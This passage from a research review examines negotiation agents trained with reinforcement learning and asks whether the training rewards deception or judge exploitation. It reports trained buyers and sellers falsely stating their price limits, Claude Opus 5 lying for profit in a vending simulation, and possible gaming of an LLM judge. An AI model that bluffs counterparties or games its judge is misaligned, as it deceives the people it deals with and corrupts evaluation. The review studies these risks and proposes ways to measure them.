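| Separate credit for each line, relationship only | 7.24 |
| Separate credit for each line, all three scores | 7.81 |

An agent trained with the same reward for every line did worse than one trained by imitation alone. The judge assigning the rewards also needed to see how the conversation ended, because a question that seems to waste time may make an agreement possible five turns later. When GPT-4o judged each line without seeing the ending, the agent scored 6.69.

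Yu and colleagues argue that the agent did not just learn to exploit the judge, because its scores also rose with four other judges and with different partners. Human ratings only partly support this claim. GPT-4o rated the new agent 0.97 points higher than one trained with the *SOTOPIA-π* method, while people rated it 0.48 points higher. Adding the relationship and knowledge scores raised GPT-4o's rating by 0.60 points and the human rating by only 0.09.

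Rewarding agents only for the relationship raised their goal scores as much as rewarding them for the goal did. Goodwill may help people get what they want, or the judge may score friendly conversations as successful when they aren't. If goodwill does help, that counts against the idea that these agents fail because they are trained to be agreeable.

### Firmer agents and honest ones

Transcripts from Liu and colleagues' buying study show how training changed the model's bargaining. A buyer with a budget of $56 wants a bottle of cologne that cost the seller $23.24. Before training, the model offers $50. When the seller asks for $60, the buyer notes privately that it wants the lowest possible price, then offers $56 and says this is its maximum. After training, it offers $10, then $25, then $30, and gets the cologne for $30.

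Training made the model act on a goal that it could already state but had acted against. It also made the buyer more persistent: against a seller instructed to refuse nearly everything, the trained buyer reached a deal in 40% of negotiations, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. This is good evidence that rewarding results can make a model pursue a goal more firmly. However, the model was not asked about tactics before and after training, so some of the improvement may come from new knowledge.

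The trained buyer also told the seller that it could go no higher than $30, though it had another $26 to spend. In the multi-buyer study, the trained seller, whose cost was $18.75, told two buyers that it couldn't go below the list price of $34.99, then sold to one of them for $32.50. Neither study counts false statements, so it is unknown whether training made them more common.

There are reasons to doubt that training taught the model to bluff. In the cologne sale, the untrained seller also bluffed, saying it couldn't go below $30. The trained buyer opened by pleading a tight budget and offering $10, which closely follows a sample message in its instructions. The untrained buyer had the same sample and didn't use it, so training may have taught the model to use a bluff that its instructions supplied.

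The rewards still give reason to expect more deception. A false claim that lowers the price is rewarded as much as an honest argument that does, and neither study penalises the falsehood. *Sotopia-RL* has the same gap. Yu and colleagues note that a misleading claim can secure a better outcome in a negotiation, and their method would reward the claim for that. They report that their agent remained safe, and *SOTOPIA-π* reports less toxic language after training, but toxicity tests don't detect lies told in polite language.

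Exploitation is easier to measure, because a program can count how often the other side accepts a deal at a loss. In the bilateral-trade benchmark, when no price could suit both sides, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of its negotiations with o3 as the buyer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. o3 almost never accepted a loss. The Qwen models' opponents almost never accepted one at any stage of the models' training. This is the only direct measurement of whether training increases exploitation, and it showed no increase. However, reinforcement learning had not made the Qwen models better bargainers, so the result is weak evidence about training that does improve bargaining.

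Claude Opus 5 lied for profit in the vending simulation and GPT-6 Astra did not, but that comparison can't show whether their training caused the difference. The effect of training would be fairly easy to test in the price games, because the transcripts record each agent's real limit next to what it told the other side. Researchers could count a buyer's false claims before and after training, then train a second buyer with a penalty for each false claim and measure how much surplus it gives up by being honest.
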